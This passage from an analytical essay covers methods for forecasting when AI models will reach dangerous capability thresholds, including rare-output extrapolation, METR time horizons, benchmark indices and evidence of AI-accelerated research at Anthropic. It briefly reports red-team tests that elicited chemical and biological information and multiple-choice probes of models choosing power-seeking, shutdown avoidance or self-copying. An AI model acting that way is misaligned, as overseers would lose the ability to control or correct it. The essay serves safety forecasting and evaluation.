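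Howe then built an artificial language in which looking back at the previous item was useful even without induction, and blocked the models from acquiring induction. The simple precursor gave a false alarm in all ten runs, while a rule that combined it with other parts of the mechanism gave none. So even a necessary precursor can mislead if models also acquire it for other reasons. This is a single-author preprint about small models, and researchers understand the mechanism of induction unusually well, whereas nobody has a comparable account of how a model carries out a cyberattack.

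The date of emergence also depends on how the forecaster defines emergence. Earlier work cited in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) dates it to either the point where performance rises fastest or the first time performance exceeds a set level. The paper itself uses the point where the performance curve first bends upwards. For safety, the set level is probably the most useful definition, because it can match the wording of a capability threshold.

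### Extrapolating from rare outputs

A model may already produce dangerous outputs, but too rarely for testers to see them. Developers typically test hundreds or thousands of queries, while users may send billions a day. If a model gives harmless answers to 1,000 typical queries, its average rate of harmful answers is probably below 0.3%, by the rule of three. At a billion queries a day, that could still mean up to three million harmful answers daily.

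*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates each test query's *elicitation probability*, which is how often the query would produce the behaviour if someone asked it repeatedly. This gives more information per query than recording only whether one answer was harmful. The paper then studies how the highest of these probabilities grows as the number of queries rises.

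The method has four steps:

1. Estimate the elicitation probability p for each query in the test, either by sampling many answers or from the probabilities that the model assigns to a particular answer.
2. Convert each p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, log S = aψ + b, where S is the share of queries with a score above ψ.
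4. For a deployment with n queries, assume that the riskiest query sits at the top 1/n of the distribution. Setting S to 1/n gives its score, and reversing step 2 gives its probability:

ψₙ = −(log n + b) / a

pₙ = exp(−exp(−ψₙ))

The slope a is negative, because fewer queries have higher scores. The published formula has a minus sign before b, which does not follow from the line in step 3. The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with extremes such as record floods. Under fairly general conditions, the highest values of very different distributions follow one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel pattern, in which the logarithm of S falls in a nearly straight line at the highest values.

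Suppose a developer tests 1,000 queries and ranks them by risk. The query at the top 1% has a one-in-a-million (10^−6) chance of producing the dangerous output, and the one at the top 0.1% has a one-in-10,000 (10^−4) chance. A tenfold increase in queries therefore cuts the exponent by a third. At the same rate, the next two tenfold increases give exponents of about −2.7 and −1.8. In a deployment with 100,000 queries, the riskiest one should have about a 1 in 60 chance of producing the output, even though a test with one answer for each of the original 1,000 queries would almost certainly have found nothing.

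Small errors in the estimates for the riskiest test queries grow with extrapolation. If the riskiest query's true chance were 1 in 20,000, the forecast would be about 1 in 160 instead of 1 in 60.

Many low risks can also add up without any single query being very risky. Jones and colleagues calculate the chance of at least one harmful output from all the elicitation probabilities:

aggregate risk = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

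With 100,000 queries that each have a 1 in 100,000 chance, the aggregate risk is 63%.

### How accurate the extrapolation was

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They had a model write 100,000 queries for each substance, made forecasts from small samples of these, and checked the forecasts against much larger samples. Across the experiments, they forecast results for up to 1,000 times as many queries as they had sampled. When they used 900 queries to predict the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

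Across all the sample sizes, that share fell to 72%, and the average error was about 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50. A simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. But some of the new method's misses must have been very large. Even if every forecast in the 72% had been off by a full factor of ten, the other 28% would have to be off by more than a factor of 2,000 on average. Most of the probabilities were tiny, so the absolute errors were small, but tiny probabilities matter when a model answers billions of queries.

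For a safety warning, underestimating a risk is usually worse than overestimating it. The new method underestimated the highest risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler one.

Most of these experiments measured the chance that a model would produce one specific sentence, because that takes little computation, though a real attacker would accept any useful answer. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked for a relevant keyword, which is still only a rough sign of useful instructions. In cases where no test query had more than a 50% chance of producing the keyword but some later query did, the method predicted this 75% of the time.

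Jones and colleagues also asked a model multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere, under up to 100,000 different sets of background instructions. On single questions, their forecasts of the highest probability that the model would choose the bad option were off by an average of 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the simpler method. When no instructions in the test sample had led the model to prefer the bad option, the errors were 14 and 18 points. For averages and similar summaries over ten questions, the simpler method had a slightly smaller average error. Choosing an answer to a multiple-choice question is also different from taking the action.

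The biggest limitation is that the test queries have to resemble real use. Jones and colleagues varied the number of queries but not the kind, while real attackers change their approach when one fails. The researchers also checked the method over only three orders of magnitude, and going from 1,000 test queries to a billion real ones means extrapolating over six. They gave no error ranges for their forecasts, so a developer using the method would have to add them, for example by repeating the calculation on different samples of queries.

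Later work has made parts of the method more practical but has not tested it at that scale. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) offers more precise estimates of individual elicitation probabilities, which the forecast could use. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) applies the method to AI agents and trains them so that their worst failures are easier to predict.

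*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) tests a related forecast on 7,725 queries, using 30% to make the forecast and the other 70% to represent deployment. The forecast was reliable, but the deployment group was only 2.3 times as large as the forecasting group. The queries were also 25 paraphrases of each of 309 originals, split at random, so nearly every original would have had versions in both groups, whereas real users will ask things that no tester thought of.

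All these forecasts estimate how often an existing model will do something, so a developer can use them to spot a danger before release, but not before the capability exists. To predict a future model's abilities, a forecaster would have to measure how often several generations of models achieve the same rare success. If the success rate on a dangerous task rose from one in a million to one in 10,000 and then to one in 500, the forecaster could extrapolate the trend before any model succeeded in an ordinary test.

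## Extrapolating a trend to a date

Forecasters can turn a rising score into a forecast by fitting a line to it and working out when the line will reach the threshold. They often use the *time horizon*, which is the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a web page with its measurements up to May 2026, covers mainly software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks. A model with a two-hour horizon at 50% success has an even chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person two hours, and when it succeeds it is usually several times faster than the person.

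### Fitting a time horizon

METR first finds out how long each task takes people. It pays professionals to attempt the task and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If nobody has tried the task or succeeded at it, a researcher estimates the length. Each model then attempts each task several times, and METR scores every attempt as a pass or a fail. METR (2026) explained in March how it fits a logistic curve to the results:

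p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × [ln h − ln t]))

Here t is the time the task takes a person, and p is the chance that the model completes it. METR estimates h and β separately for each model. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and p is one half, so h is the 50% horizon. The slope β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Solving for t gives the horizon at any other success rate:

horizon at success rate p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

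For Claude Opus 4.6, h was 12 hours. Its 80% horizon was only about 70 minutes, which implies a β of about 0.6.

### From a horizon to a date

If the horizon doubles at regular intervals, the date on which it reaches a threshold is

crossing date = start date + doubling time × log₂(threshold / current level)

Suppose the threshold is a working month, or 167 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 12 hours in February 2026, so the horizon has to grow about 14-fold, or 3.8 doublings, to reach the threshold.

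The doubling time depends on which models the forecaster includes. In January 2026, METR (2026) put it at 89 days for models released since 2024 and 196 days for the whole series since 2019. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives four months for METR's earlier chart. The table uses doubling times of 89 days, four months, and, as a slow case, 207 days.

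| Doubling time | Horizon reaches 167 hours | Implied horizon in early September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | January 2027 | 62 hours |
| Four months | May 2027 | 40 hours |
| 207 days | April 2028 | 24 hours |

The dates are 15 months apart, although the starting point and the threshold are the same. They show how sensitive the result is to the doubling time and are not forecasts.

A newer measurement allows a rough check. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updated METR's results with a new set of tasks, some much longer than the old ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the doubling time is now about 3.6 months. OpenAI began releasing Astra in early September. If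 a working week is 40 hours, Astra falls almost exactly on the four-month line. Some of that agreement is luck, because the starting value was very uncertain and the two sets of tasks may not give comparable results. If we extrapolate from Astra with a doubling time of 3.6 months, the horizon reaches 167 hours in April 2027.

The formula also assumes that growth is exponential. METR compared exponential, linear and hyperbolic curves on models released up to March 2025, and the exponential fitted much better. That is good evidence that past growth was exponential, but it doesn't guarantee that the next four doublings will take as long as the last four.

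### When the tasks run out

An error in the current level also moves the date, by one doubling time for each factor of two. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6's horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours. With a four-month doubling time, the crossing date could be anywhere from July 2026 to October 2027. The early end of that range has already passed, and Astra's horizon in September was still about a week.

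The interval is so wide because a good estimate needs tasks the model fails as well as tasks it completes. METR's old suite had about 230 tasks, and none took a person more than 30 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest, so few tasks remained that could show the limit of its ability. METR now warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable with that suite. In June 2026, it obtained three incompatible values for GPT-5.6 Sol and did not consider them robust.

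With so few long tasks, the horizon also depends on statistical details. Until March 2026, METR's fitting method included a penalty on steep slopes, which made every curve slightly too shallow. This raised the 50% horizon for strong models, and removing the penalty lowered recent values by up to 20%. With a four-month doubling time, a 20% reduction delays the crossing date by about 39 days.

Other choices affect the estimated horizon more. Claude Opus 4.6 occasionally failed tasks that take a person less than 15 minutes. When METR changed those failures to successes, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better. The logistic curve treats a failure on a very easy task as extremely unlikely, so a few such failures flatten the curve, which then crosses 50% at a longer task length. Using only the tasks that METR keeps private cut the horizon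 to just over 7 hours. When METR asked about this, Anthropic said it had not trained on the public tasks. METR suspects that the drop mostly reflects how much a handful of tasks can affect the estimate.

The human times are noisy as well. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts are within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and that 80% of researchers' estimates are within a factor of four. The longest task times are therefore probably overestimates, which inflates the horizons of the strongest models. Correcting for this might lower Claude Opus 4.6's horizon by 25% to 40%, but METR is very unsure of the size of the effect.

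An error that inflates the measured horizon of only the newest models makes the forecast date too early, because it both shortens the estimated doubling time and reduces the number of doublings left. Suppose the measured horizon rises eightfold in a year to 12 hours. The doubling time is then four months, and the horizon would reach 167 hours in about 15 months. If the true value for the newest model is 40% lower, the horizon rose only 4.8-fold. The doubling time is then 5.3 months, there are 4.5 doublings left instead of 3.8, and the wait is 24 months.

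### Fifty per cent or eighty?

The choice of success rate can move the date by more than any of METR's statistical corrections. An 80% horizon of 70 minutes would have to double 7.2 times to reach a working month (167 hours). METR finds that the 50% and 80% horizons grow at very similar rates. If both double every four months, the 80% horizon would reach a working month in June 2028, 13 months after the 50% horizon.

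Which success rate to use depends on the threat. A low rate may be enough for an attacker who can retry unnoticed, but an attacker whose first failure alerts the defenders needs a high one. Retrying also helps less than a 50% success rate suggests. If each attempt at a task had an independent 50% chance of success, five attempts would solve 97% of tasks. But on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third and always failed at another third, so even a great many attempts would solve only about two-thirds.

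### Six routes to a benchmark score

Time horizons are expensive to measure because people have to do the tasks too. A forecaster can instead extrapolate scores on ordinary benchmarks. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) compared six ways of doing this. Each starts from either a model's release date or the computing power used to train it. Two of the six go straight to the benchmark score by fitting an S-shaped curve, which levels off at the maximum score. The other four first predict a measure of general capability with a straight line, then use an S-shaped curve to turn that into a score:

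capability = c × (date or log compute) + d

score = 1 / (1 + e^−(e₁ × capability + f))

Here c, d, e₁ and f are constants fitted to past models. The researchers tried two measures of general capability. One was the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a site where users choose the better of two models' answers. The other was PC-1, the first principal component of a table of benchmark scores, which is the weighted combination of scores that captures the most variation between models.

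PC-1 comes from work on *observational scaling laws* by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024). Developers ordinarily derive a scaling law by training models of different sizes and measuring how they improve, but Ruan and his colleagues used existing public models. They found that one component explained about 80% of the variation in benchmark scores, though their forecasts used three components. Within a model family, capability rises in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute, and families differ in how efficiently they turn compute into capability. The score on a particular task then follows an S-shaped curve as capability rises.

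This makes it possible to predict a large model's score from smaller models in the same family. But a forecaster has to test models from a new family before predicting how its larger models will score, and a trend line fitted to one family misses algorithmic improvements introduced in the next. Release date is a cruder input, but it reflects both growing compute and better algorithms. Companies also publish release dates, but they now rarely disclose the training compute of their leading models.

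Pimpale and colleagues sorted 38 models by release date into four groups for their backtest. They fitted each method to the first group and predicted the second, then fitted it to the first two and predicted the third, and so on. They did this for six benchmarks and counted only the errors for models that were the best of their time. The table gives the typical (root-mean-square) error in percentage points.

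| Intermediate measure | Starting from compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Elo rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| PC-1 | 10.5 | 8.2 |

The route from release date through PC-1 performed best in the backtest, but only slightly better than the Elo route. The test included so few leading models that the difference could easily be due to chance. Some test periods lasted only two months, so the backtest is weak evidence about forecasts a year or more ahead.

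Pimpale and colleagues used the Elo method for their real forecasts because Elo ratings were available for almost all leading models. They predicted January 2026 scores on three benchmarks: SWE-bench Verified, which consists of real software bugs to fix; Cybench, a set of hacking exercises; and RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks where a score of 1 is the expert baseline. They made separate forecasts for a simple agent and for the best publicly known one.

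| Benchmark | Simple agent | Best public agent |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | No forecast |

The best published score on SWE-bench Verified at the start of 2026 was about 81%, by Claude Opus 4.5, so the forecast for the best agents was about six points too high. That is within the typical error of the backtest. The method seems to have underestimated the pace of progress on Cybench. It gave December 2026 as the most likely date for a score of 90%, with a 95% interval from April 2026 to April 2029, but leading models reached about 93% before December. The RE-Bench forecast of 0.73 is harder to judge. Claude Opus 4.6 passed four of the five RE-Bench tasks in 86% to 100% of attempts in METR's tests, but METR converts the scores into passes and fails, so these results can't be compared directly with the forecast.

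The simple agent shows how much a forecast date depends on elicitation. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified, while the best public agent with the same model solved 62%. The forecast for reaching 90% was March 2026 with the best agents and January 2028 with the simple one. A tester who relies on the simple agent for early warning could therefore expect a capability almost two years after people who put more effort into using the model have it.

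For RE-Bench, the 95% interval for matching the experts ran from August 2025 to May 2033. Its width reflects the small amount of data, but a range of nearly eight years is little help to a company deciding when to build safeguards. Pimpale and colleagues also warned that their forecast dates might be too late, because their method left out the gains from models that use more computing power to reason.

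### A scale that outlasts its benchmarks

A trend on a single benchmark ends when models approach the maximum score, often within months. The *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI) avoids this by combining many benchmarks into one scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind it. They model the score of model m on benchmark b as

score = 1 / (1 + e^−α(C − D))

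where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. Ho and colleagues fitted all the values together, using 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. To fix the zero point and the units, they set the difficulty of one older benchmark, WinoGrande, to 0 and its slope to 1. The published ECI uses the same approach with rescaled numbers.

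Scores from models tested on both an old benchmark and a new one can place the two benchmarks on a common scale. Suppose both have a slope of 1, and a model scores 90% on the old one and 10% on the new one. By the formula, the model's capability is 2.2 units above the old benchmark's difficulty and 2.2 below the new one's, so the new benchmark is 4.4 units harder. A later model that scores 50% on the new benchmark is 2.2 units more capable than the earlier model, even if it is never tested on the old one.

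On this scale GPT-4 scored 1.60 and GPT-5 scored 2.65. The best models improved by 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 0.67. Ho and colleagues also found a fairly close relationship with METR's time horizons:

time horizon in minutes = e^(3.69C − 4.58)

By this formula, a horizon of 167 hours corresponds to a capability of about 3.74. At 0.55 units a year from GPT-5 in August 2025, the best models would reach that level around the end of July 2027. The interval for the pace gives a range from March 2027 to January 2028. The July estimate roughly agrees with the May 2027 date from the four-month doubling time, but it is only a partial check because the conversion uses METR's horizons.

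A common scale is useful for measuring general progress, but a model can be better or worse at a dangerous capability than its score on that scale predicts. Claude models did better than their overall capability predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images. A model trained heavily on hacking could be better at cyber tasks than its ECI predicts. Ho and colleagues think they have probably overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because most models still score close to zero on them. If so, a forecaster who used one of these benchmarks as a threshold would get a date that is too late.

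### Britain's cyber series

The closest thing to a trend line for a dangerous capability is AISI's measure of the length of cyber tasks that models can complete. AISI first estimated that this length doubled every eight months, then revised the estimate to 4.7 months. Newer models have exceeded both trends.

Revising the doubling time from eight months to 4.7 raises the yearly growth in task length from 2.8-fold to 5.9-fold. If models can complete attacks that take an expert one hour, and the dangerous level is 40 hours, the threshold is 5.3 doublings away. Models would reach it in 43 months at the first rate and 25 at the second. A developer who had planned its safeguards around the first estimate would have 18 fewer months to prepare them.

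A model above the trend line makes the forecast date earlier, by an amount that depends on why the model is above the line. If a single advance put it at four times the level the trend predicts, and progress then continues at the same pace as before, the date is earlier by the time two doublings take, or about nine months at the newer rate. If the model is the start of a steeper trend, the shift is larger the further away the threshold is. One or two models are not enough to tell these cases apart, so a forecaster should give both dates until there is better evidence of a change of pace.

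Cyber tests also become too easy to measure the newest models. The original Astra beat AISI's Zero Energy network on every attempt, which gives only a lower limit on its ability, so the trend line loses its newest and most important point. Such a test takes five months to build, and with a 4.7-month doubling time, the length of task that models can handle more than doubles in that time.

A forecast outside cyber also underestimated progress. *Think Fast*, a study of how well models answer without writing out their reasoning, used data up to April 2026. Its median prediction was that the time horizon for such answers could exceed seven minutes by 2028, and it expected 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts Astra between eight minutes and an hour, probably at 15 to 40 minutes. Even eight minutes is above the level predicted for 2028, though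 Astra's scores were close to the maximum the tasks allow and the estimate is rough.

### From test tasks to real harm

The crossing formula gives a date for a test result, but predicting when harm would follow is much harder. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that almost nothing about real-world effects can be inferred from the horizon, and cites METR's own list of differences between its tasks and ordinary work. All of METR's tasks can be scored automatically, and none involves other agents who cooperate or compete with the model. Few of the tasks limit the model's resources, and very few penalize a single mistake.

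Witkin goes too far, since a model that can debug complex software for hours can clearly do more than one that can't. But the differences matter a great deal for cyberattacks, where one careless step can expose the whole operation to the defenders.

Figures from inside AI companies also suggest a large gap. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam calculates that models succeed 80% of the time on real tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. The 80% horizons expected from METR's data and the ECI are 41 and 33 times as long. With a four-month doubling time, a 33-fold gap amounts to a delay of about 20 months. Naam thinks the delay is longer, because the gap has been growing.

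Part of this gap comes from how each side measures human time. METR's testers are skilled but new to the task. Someone who already knows the project can be up to ten times faster, according to the estimate Naam gives. If the companies' figures are based on such people, this difference could explain most of the gap, leaving a factor of three or four.

OpenAI's own data suggest faster progress than Naam finds. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the success rate of the company's agents rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Agents in October thus did better on the longer tasks than agents in March had done on tasks half as long, so at that level of reliability the horizon more than doubled in seven months. Naam looks at 80% reliability, where he finds much slower growth between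 June and October. Both can be right if agents now sometimes succeed at longer tasks but still make mistakes on short ones. Researchers may also have started giving the agents harder work, which would hide some of the improvement.

Success also depends on the kind of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% at writing code for the systems that run its models. Models did poorly on the tasks in METR's November update that call for judgement. Newsroom America reports that METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. AI systems may therefore become capable of a dangerous project later if it depends on choosing a good research direction than if a computer can score every step. Finding and exploiting software flaws is closer to the kind a computer can score, because an exploit either works or fails,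 so trends in test results are probably a better guide to cyber capabilities than to biological ones.

Harm can also come before a model reaches the threshold. The July break-in at Hugging Face came weeks before OpenAI first reported that a model might be at Critical. A forecaster who correctly predicted the August date for Critical but treated it as the earliest date for a serious intrusion would have expected the first one weeks too late.

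## Detecting a change of pace: AI that speeds up AI research

Forecasters who extrapolate a date assume that progress will continue at its current pace. AI systems that do AI research could make that assumption false, because each improved model would help build the next one sooner. Forecasters can confirm such an acceleration only after progress has moved some way from its earlier trend. They also have no earlier case to learn from, because AI has never before doubled the pace of its own development.

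### Thresholds based on pace

Anthropic's threshold is a sustained twofold acceleration attributable to AI. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, describes this as the company's AI speeding up research enough to fit two years of progress into one. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better successors. By the time it reaches the threshold, Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens inside its AI development.

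OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement is much higher. A model reaches it if it works as a superhuman research scientist, or if it enables a sustained speedup, over several months, in which OpenAI produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time this took in 2024. The September 2025 edition of Google's framework refers to progress well above historical rates but gives no number.

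A company's pace of research is harder to test than a model's skill. The tests OpenAI used to place GPT-6.2 Astra past the High threshold could not show that a company is moving twice as fast, because its pace also depends on how many copies of the model it runs and how much computing power it has for experiments.

"Twice as fast" also needs a baseline. Suppose that without AI, progress would have slowed to 80% of its old pace because researchers had already found the easy improvements, and that with AI it runs at 160%. Progress is then 1.6 times as fast as it was in the past and twice as fast as it would be without AI. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report used research done without AI as the baseline, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Most outside estimates use the past, because nobody can observe how fast progress would have been without AI.

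### How long a bend takes to show

Anterola and colleagues propose measuring progress on a common scale, fixing a baseline trend from past models, and then testing whether a new model departs from that trend. How soon this test can detect a speed-up depends on the size of the speed-up and the noise in the scores.

Suppose an index rises 15 points a year and the pace doubles. The models then gain an extra 1.25 points a month over the old trend. If the noise in a score has a standard deviation of 2 points, a departure of two standard deviations is 4 points, which takes about three months to build up. In general,

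months needed = 2 × noise / [(yearly rise / 12) × (speed-up − 1)]

| Speed-up | Extra points a month | Months to reach 4 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 0.4 | 11 |
| 1.5 | 0.6 | 6 |
| 2 | 1.25 | 3 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.8 |

These times are optimistic, because when the true departure is 4 points, a noisy score has only an even chance of showing at least that much. For a 95% chance, the forecaster must wait until the departure is about 7.3 points, which takes nearly six months when the pace doubles. Checking every month can also produce false alarms. Even if the pace hasn't changed, the score has about a 2% chance of exceeding the limit at each check, so 12 monthly checks have a 24% chance of at least one false alarm if they are independent.

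The old pace is uncertain too. An improvement of 1.10 units a year in new models on Ho and colleagues' scale would be twice their central estimate of the old pace, but anywhere from 1.6 to 2.4 times the old pace across that estimate's 95% interval.

Ho and colleagues tested their method for detecting changes of pace on simulated data, where they knew the true pace, and found that it could detect a rapid acceleration. A method that failed this test would be no good on real scores. But in real data nobody knows when an acceleration began, and a forecaster who tries many starting dates will find some that make an ordinary run of good models look like an acceleration.

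Estimates of a change of pace can vary widely, even for a single strong model. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it estimated the change in slope at 1.86 to 4.28 times, depending on the analysis. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, a post on the blog forecastingaifutures, converted the jump in the model's ECI score into 2.86 doublings of the time horizon in two months, from about 12 hours to 87. Five months later, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a time horizon of only about a working week on METR's newer tasks. The 87-hour estimate was therefore probably too high, although the two companies' models may have different strengths.

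### Bends with other causes

The tests themselves can bend a curve. On a multiple-choice test, weak models all score near the level of guessing, so early progress is invisible and later progress looks sudden. Epoch AI corrects for this in an index built from WeirdML, a set of machine-learning tasks:

corrected score = (raw score − guessing score) / (highest possible score − guessing score)

The correction sets negative results to zero. If guessing gives 25% and the highest possible score is 95%, a raw score of 60% becomes 50%. It also allows for faulty questions that no model can fully solve, which would otherwise make progress seem to slow near the top of the scale.

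A total can accelerate even when none of its parts does. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd found that the combined revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold, so the total sped up largely because Anthropic made up a growing share of it. Similarly, the best AI score worldwide can start rising faster when a company with a steeper trend takes the lead. Fitting a separate trend to each company avoids this problem but leaves fewer models for each trend.

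### What Anthropic reported before November

In May 2026, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion that AI was not dangerously accelerating the company's research. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions, and had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before automating all of it.

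By August, Anthropic acknowledged that AI was significantly speeding up its research, but did not believe the pace had doubled. In September it still found no sustained doubling. According to Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 that month put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more. The true figure could therefore be below or above twofold.

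### METR's eleven weeks inside the company

Anthropic had meanwhile invited METR to examine its internal data. METR's report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), came out on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked on it from 12 August to 29 October and interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees. Anthropic also gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and staffing, measures of how efficient its algorithms were, and its spending on AI agents. METR took no payment but received free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for analysing the data.

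METR measured progress with the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. It would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3.

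The confidence interval excludes an unchanged pace, but it understates how much the estimate depends on the choice of analysis. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 across reasonable alternatives, and *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that it fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other developers. METR says the lower figure could arise because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' abilities, in which case 1.9 is too high, or because other companies may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, which would make the comparison misleading.

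Unreleased models provided some of the strongest evidence for a lasting acceleration. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three, Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, whose training finished between July and October. Mowshowitz notes that the public models alone are also consistent with Mythos Preview being a one-off jump, after which progress returned to its old pace. On an index that usually rises 15 points a year, a single extra jump of 13.5 points would also make one year's progress look 1.9 times as fast, but the following year's would be normal. Scores for the newer internal models kept rising faster than the old trend. These models are also the reason METR's figure is higher than the 1.7 in the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Outsiders who could test only released models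 would have been slower to detect the acceleration.

METR lists reasons its estimate could be wrong in either direction. The AECI covers tasks whose answers are easy to check, so it may exaggerate progress on messier work. Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster by comparison. On the other hand, some growth rates had risen again recently, and the AECI had sometimes understated the growth of real-world effects.

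Redaction is the biggest obstacle to checking the estimate. METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR acknowledges that the public therefore has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal.

Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, replied the same day. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the work. He defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster. The second reason is a reasonable safety argument, but the redactions also protect Anthropic's business, and outsiders can't tell how much each reason influenced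 a particular cut. McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis, including where it stood against its thresholds.

### Did AI cause the acceleration?

Finding a bend is easier than finding its cause, because more computing power, more staff and better methods can all make the curve steeper. METR is confident that training compute did not cause this bend. Anthropic uses more compute every year, but this would bend the line only if compute began to grow faster. Compute that grows by the same factor each year produces a straight line on the index.

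If compute kept growing at its old rate, everything else had to speed up by more than the total:

speed-up of everything else = (total speed-up − s) / (1 − s)

Here s is the share of the old pace that came from growth in compute. If that share was half, a total speed-up of 1.9 means everything else contributed 2.8 times as much as before. This helps explain why METR regards a large acceleration as surprising. Returns to research usually diminish, so the other inputs would have to grow a lot to contribute that much.

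METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though it thinks other causes played a large role in late 2025. Hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration, but according to Rodriguez, METR does not think they can explain why it has lasted.

That argument is not conclusive, because a better way to train models can have a lasting effect on the pace of progress. Epoch AI found that the best ECI scores began rising 90% faster in April 2024, almost exactly the size of METR's later estimate, and kept rising at the faster rate. The change roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, and with more use of reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward. METR's baseline begins in March 2024, so METR isn't simply measuring the same speedup again.

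Evidence from Anthropic's staff supports a role for AI but doesn't show how large that role is. In informal polls on Slack, the company's messaging system, people using the best internal model estimated on average that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR considered this very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. Interviewees told METR that AI mainly assisted researchers and rarely made fully autonomous contributions.

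Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, started from the amount of code instead. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa concluded that AI coding agents had more than doubled what each researcher could achieve, if the new code was as good and as concise as the old. Others at METR disagreed. In a common economic formula, research output is proportional to the amount of code raised to the power of coding's share of the work. Eight times as much code would then double output (8^(1/3) = 2) if coding is a third of the work, but raise it by only about 50% if coding is a fifth. Even if each researcher's output doubled, progress might not, because experiments still need computing time.

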